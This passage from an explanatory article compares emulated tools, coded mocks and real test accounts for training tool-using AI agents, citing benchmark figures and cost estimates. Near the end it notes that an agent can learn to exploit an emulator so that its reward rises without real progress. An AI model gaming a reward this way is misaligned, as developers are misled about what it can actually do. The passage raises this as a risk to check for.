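| Qwen3-8B, BFCL multi-turn | 39.9% | 39.8% | 44.5% | 46.4% |

Agent World Model didn't improve either agent's total. EnvScaler raised the smaller agent's scores on both tests, but the larger agent's only on BFCL. Exact records are evidently not enough to make training useful. Tang and colleagues point out that generated environments stay fixed once built, so their tasks may be too easy for a strong agent or too hard for a weak one. Their method adjusts the difficulty as the agent improves, and removing this adjustment lowered the larger agent's BFCL score from 46.4% to 41.5%.

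The team that ran these comparisons has a competing method and may not have tuned the other two as carefully. Differences of a few tasks may also be noise. DeepSeek's better results with generated code came from a far larger model and a different set of tasks, so they don't conflict with this table.

Generated tools can pass their unit tests and still behave differently from the real service. An agent that will handle real refunds therefore needs to train with a mock whose responses developers have compared with those from the payments company's service.

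### Matching the choice to the task

The best starting point is to ask whether a later step depends on exact data. A trained emulator can be very accurate in a small, well-defined world. Li and colleagues cite a study in which such models correctly predicted the next state about 99% of the time in structured text games. Emulators did much worse on changes to business records. So code should track any balance, stock level or booking that the agent can change, while an emulator can handle lookups that the agent's actions don't affect.

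Agents can't safely train on live accounts when their actions are irreversible, because they learn partly by making mistakes. Developers can run final tests with accounts and email addresses they own. Agents can train on real tools when a container fully confines their actions, such as deleting files in a disposable copy of a code repository. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's agents trained this way.

Emulation suits a service that changes often, since editing a description is quicker than rewriting and retesting code. Suppose each change costs $2,000 to fix in the checked mock and almost nothing to describe to the emulator. Under the cost formula and the earlier figures, the existing mock then stays cheaper only if the shop runs more than about 23,000 episodes between changes. This assumes that someone notices the change, because an emulator with an outdated description is just as wrong as an outdated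 mock.

When success depends partly on what the user thinks, a better mock won't help much. For an agent that drafts complaint letters, the shop would do better to spend the money on a trained user simulator and tests with people.

Under these rules, the refund desk uses code to keep the records, an emulator to write only the free text, and a separate judge to decide whether the customer consented.

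### A staged order

The mixture can also change during training. One sensible order is to start with many kinds of emulated tools, then move to exact mocks of the services that matter, and keep a few episodes on real test accounts for evaluation. Nobody seems to have compared this whole sequence with others, but there is evidence for parts of it.

Emulation is most useful early in training, when the agent must learn to read a tool's description and form a valid call. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to create 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. Qwen3 models trained on attempts made in these environments improved on several benchmarks, including some with real services.

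Simia's results suggest that imitation accounts for most of the benefit at this stage. On τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 23.8% before training and 35.7% after imitating about 5,000 existing examples. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 and o4-mini expand those examples into 90,000 invented ones, and the model trained on these averaged 49.3%. Reinforcement learning with emulated tools then added only 1.7 points. Some of the gain from imitation probably came from copying stronger models, but imitation can still give a developer a head start without giving the agent much time to find the emulator's weaknesses.

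Tang and colleagues likewise suggest emulation as a warm-up, and in GTM's retrieval experiment a short emulated stage followed by the real tool worked as well as using the real tool throughout. To decide when to end the emulated stage, the shop can test the agent on the coded mock every few steps and switch once the score there stops improving. It shouldn't rely on the emulated reward for this decision, because that reward can keep rising while the agent learns to exploit the emulator.

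Most of the reinforcement learning should then use the mocks, where the agent's actions have consistent effects and a program can check the result. This stage should include timeouts and other faults, as well as refusals and awkward cases that generated task sets tend to leave out. A few emulated tools can stay in the mix so that the agent doesn't get used to a single interface.

The shop should keep the real test account out of training. An agent trained on it could adapt to the quirks of the test mode, and the shop would have no independent check left. Testing also needs far fewer episodes than training. At the illustrative price of $0.60 each, 300 episodes would cost $180, plus $3,000 to set up the account.

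To measure q, the shop can replay 300 rewarded episodes on the test account. If 15 fail, q is about 5%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The shop can then replace the guess in the cost formula with this figure.
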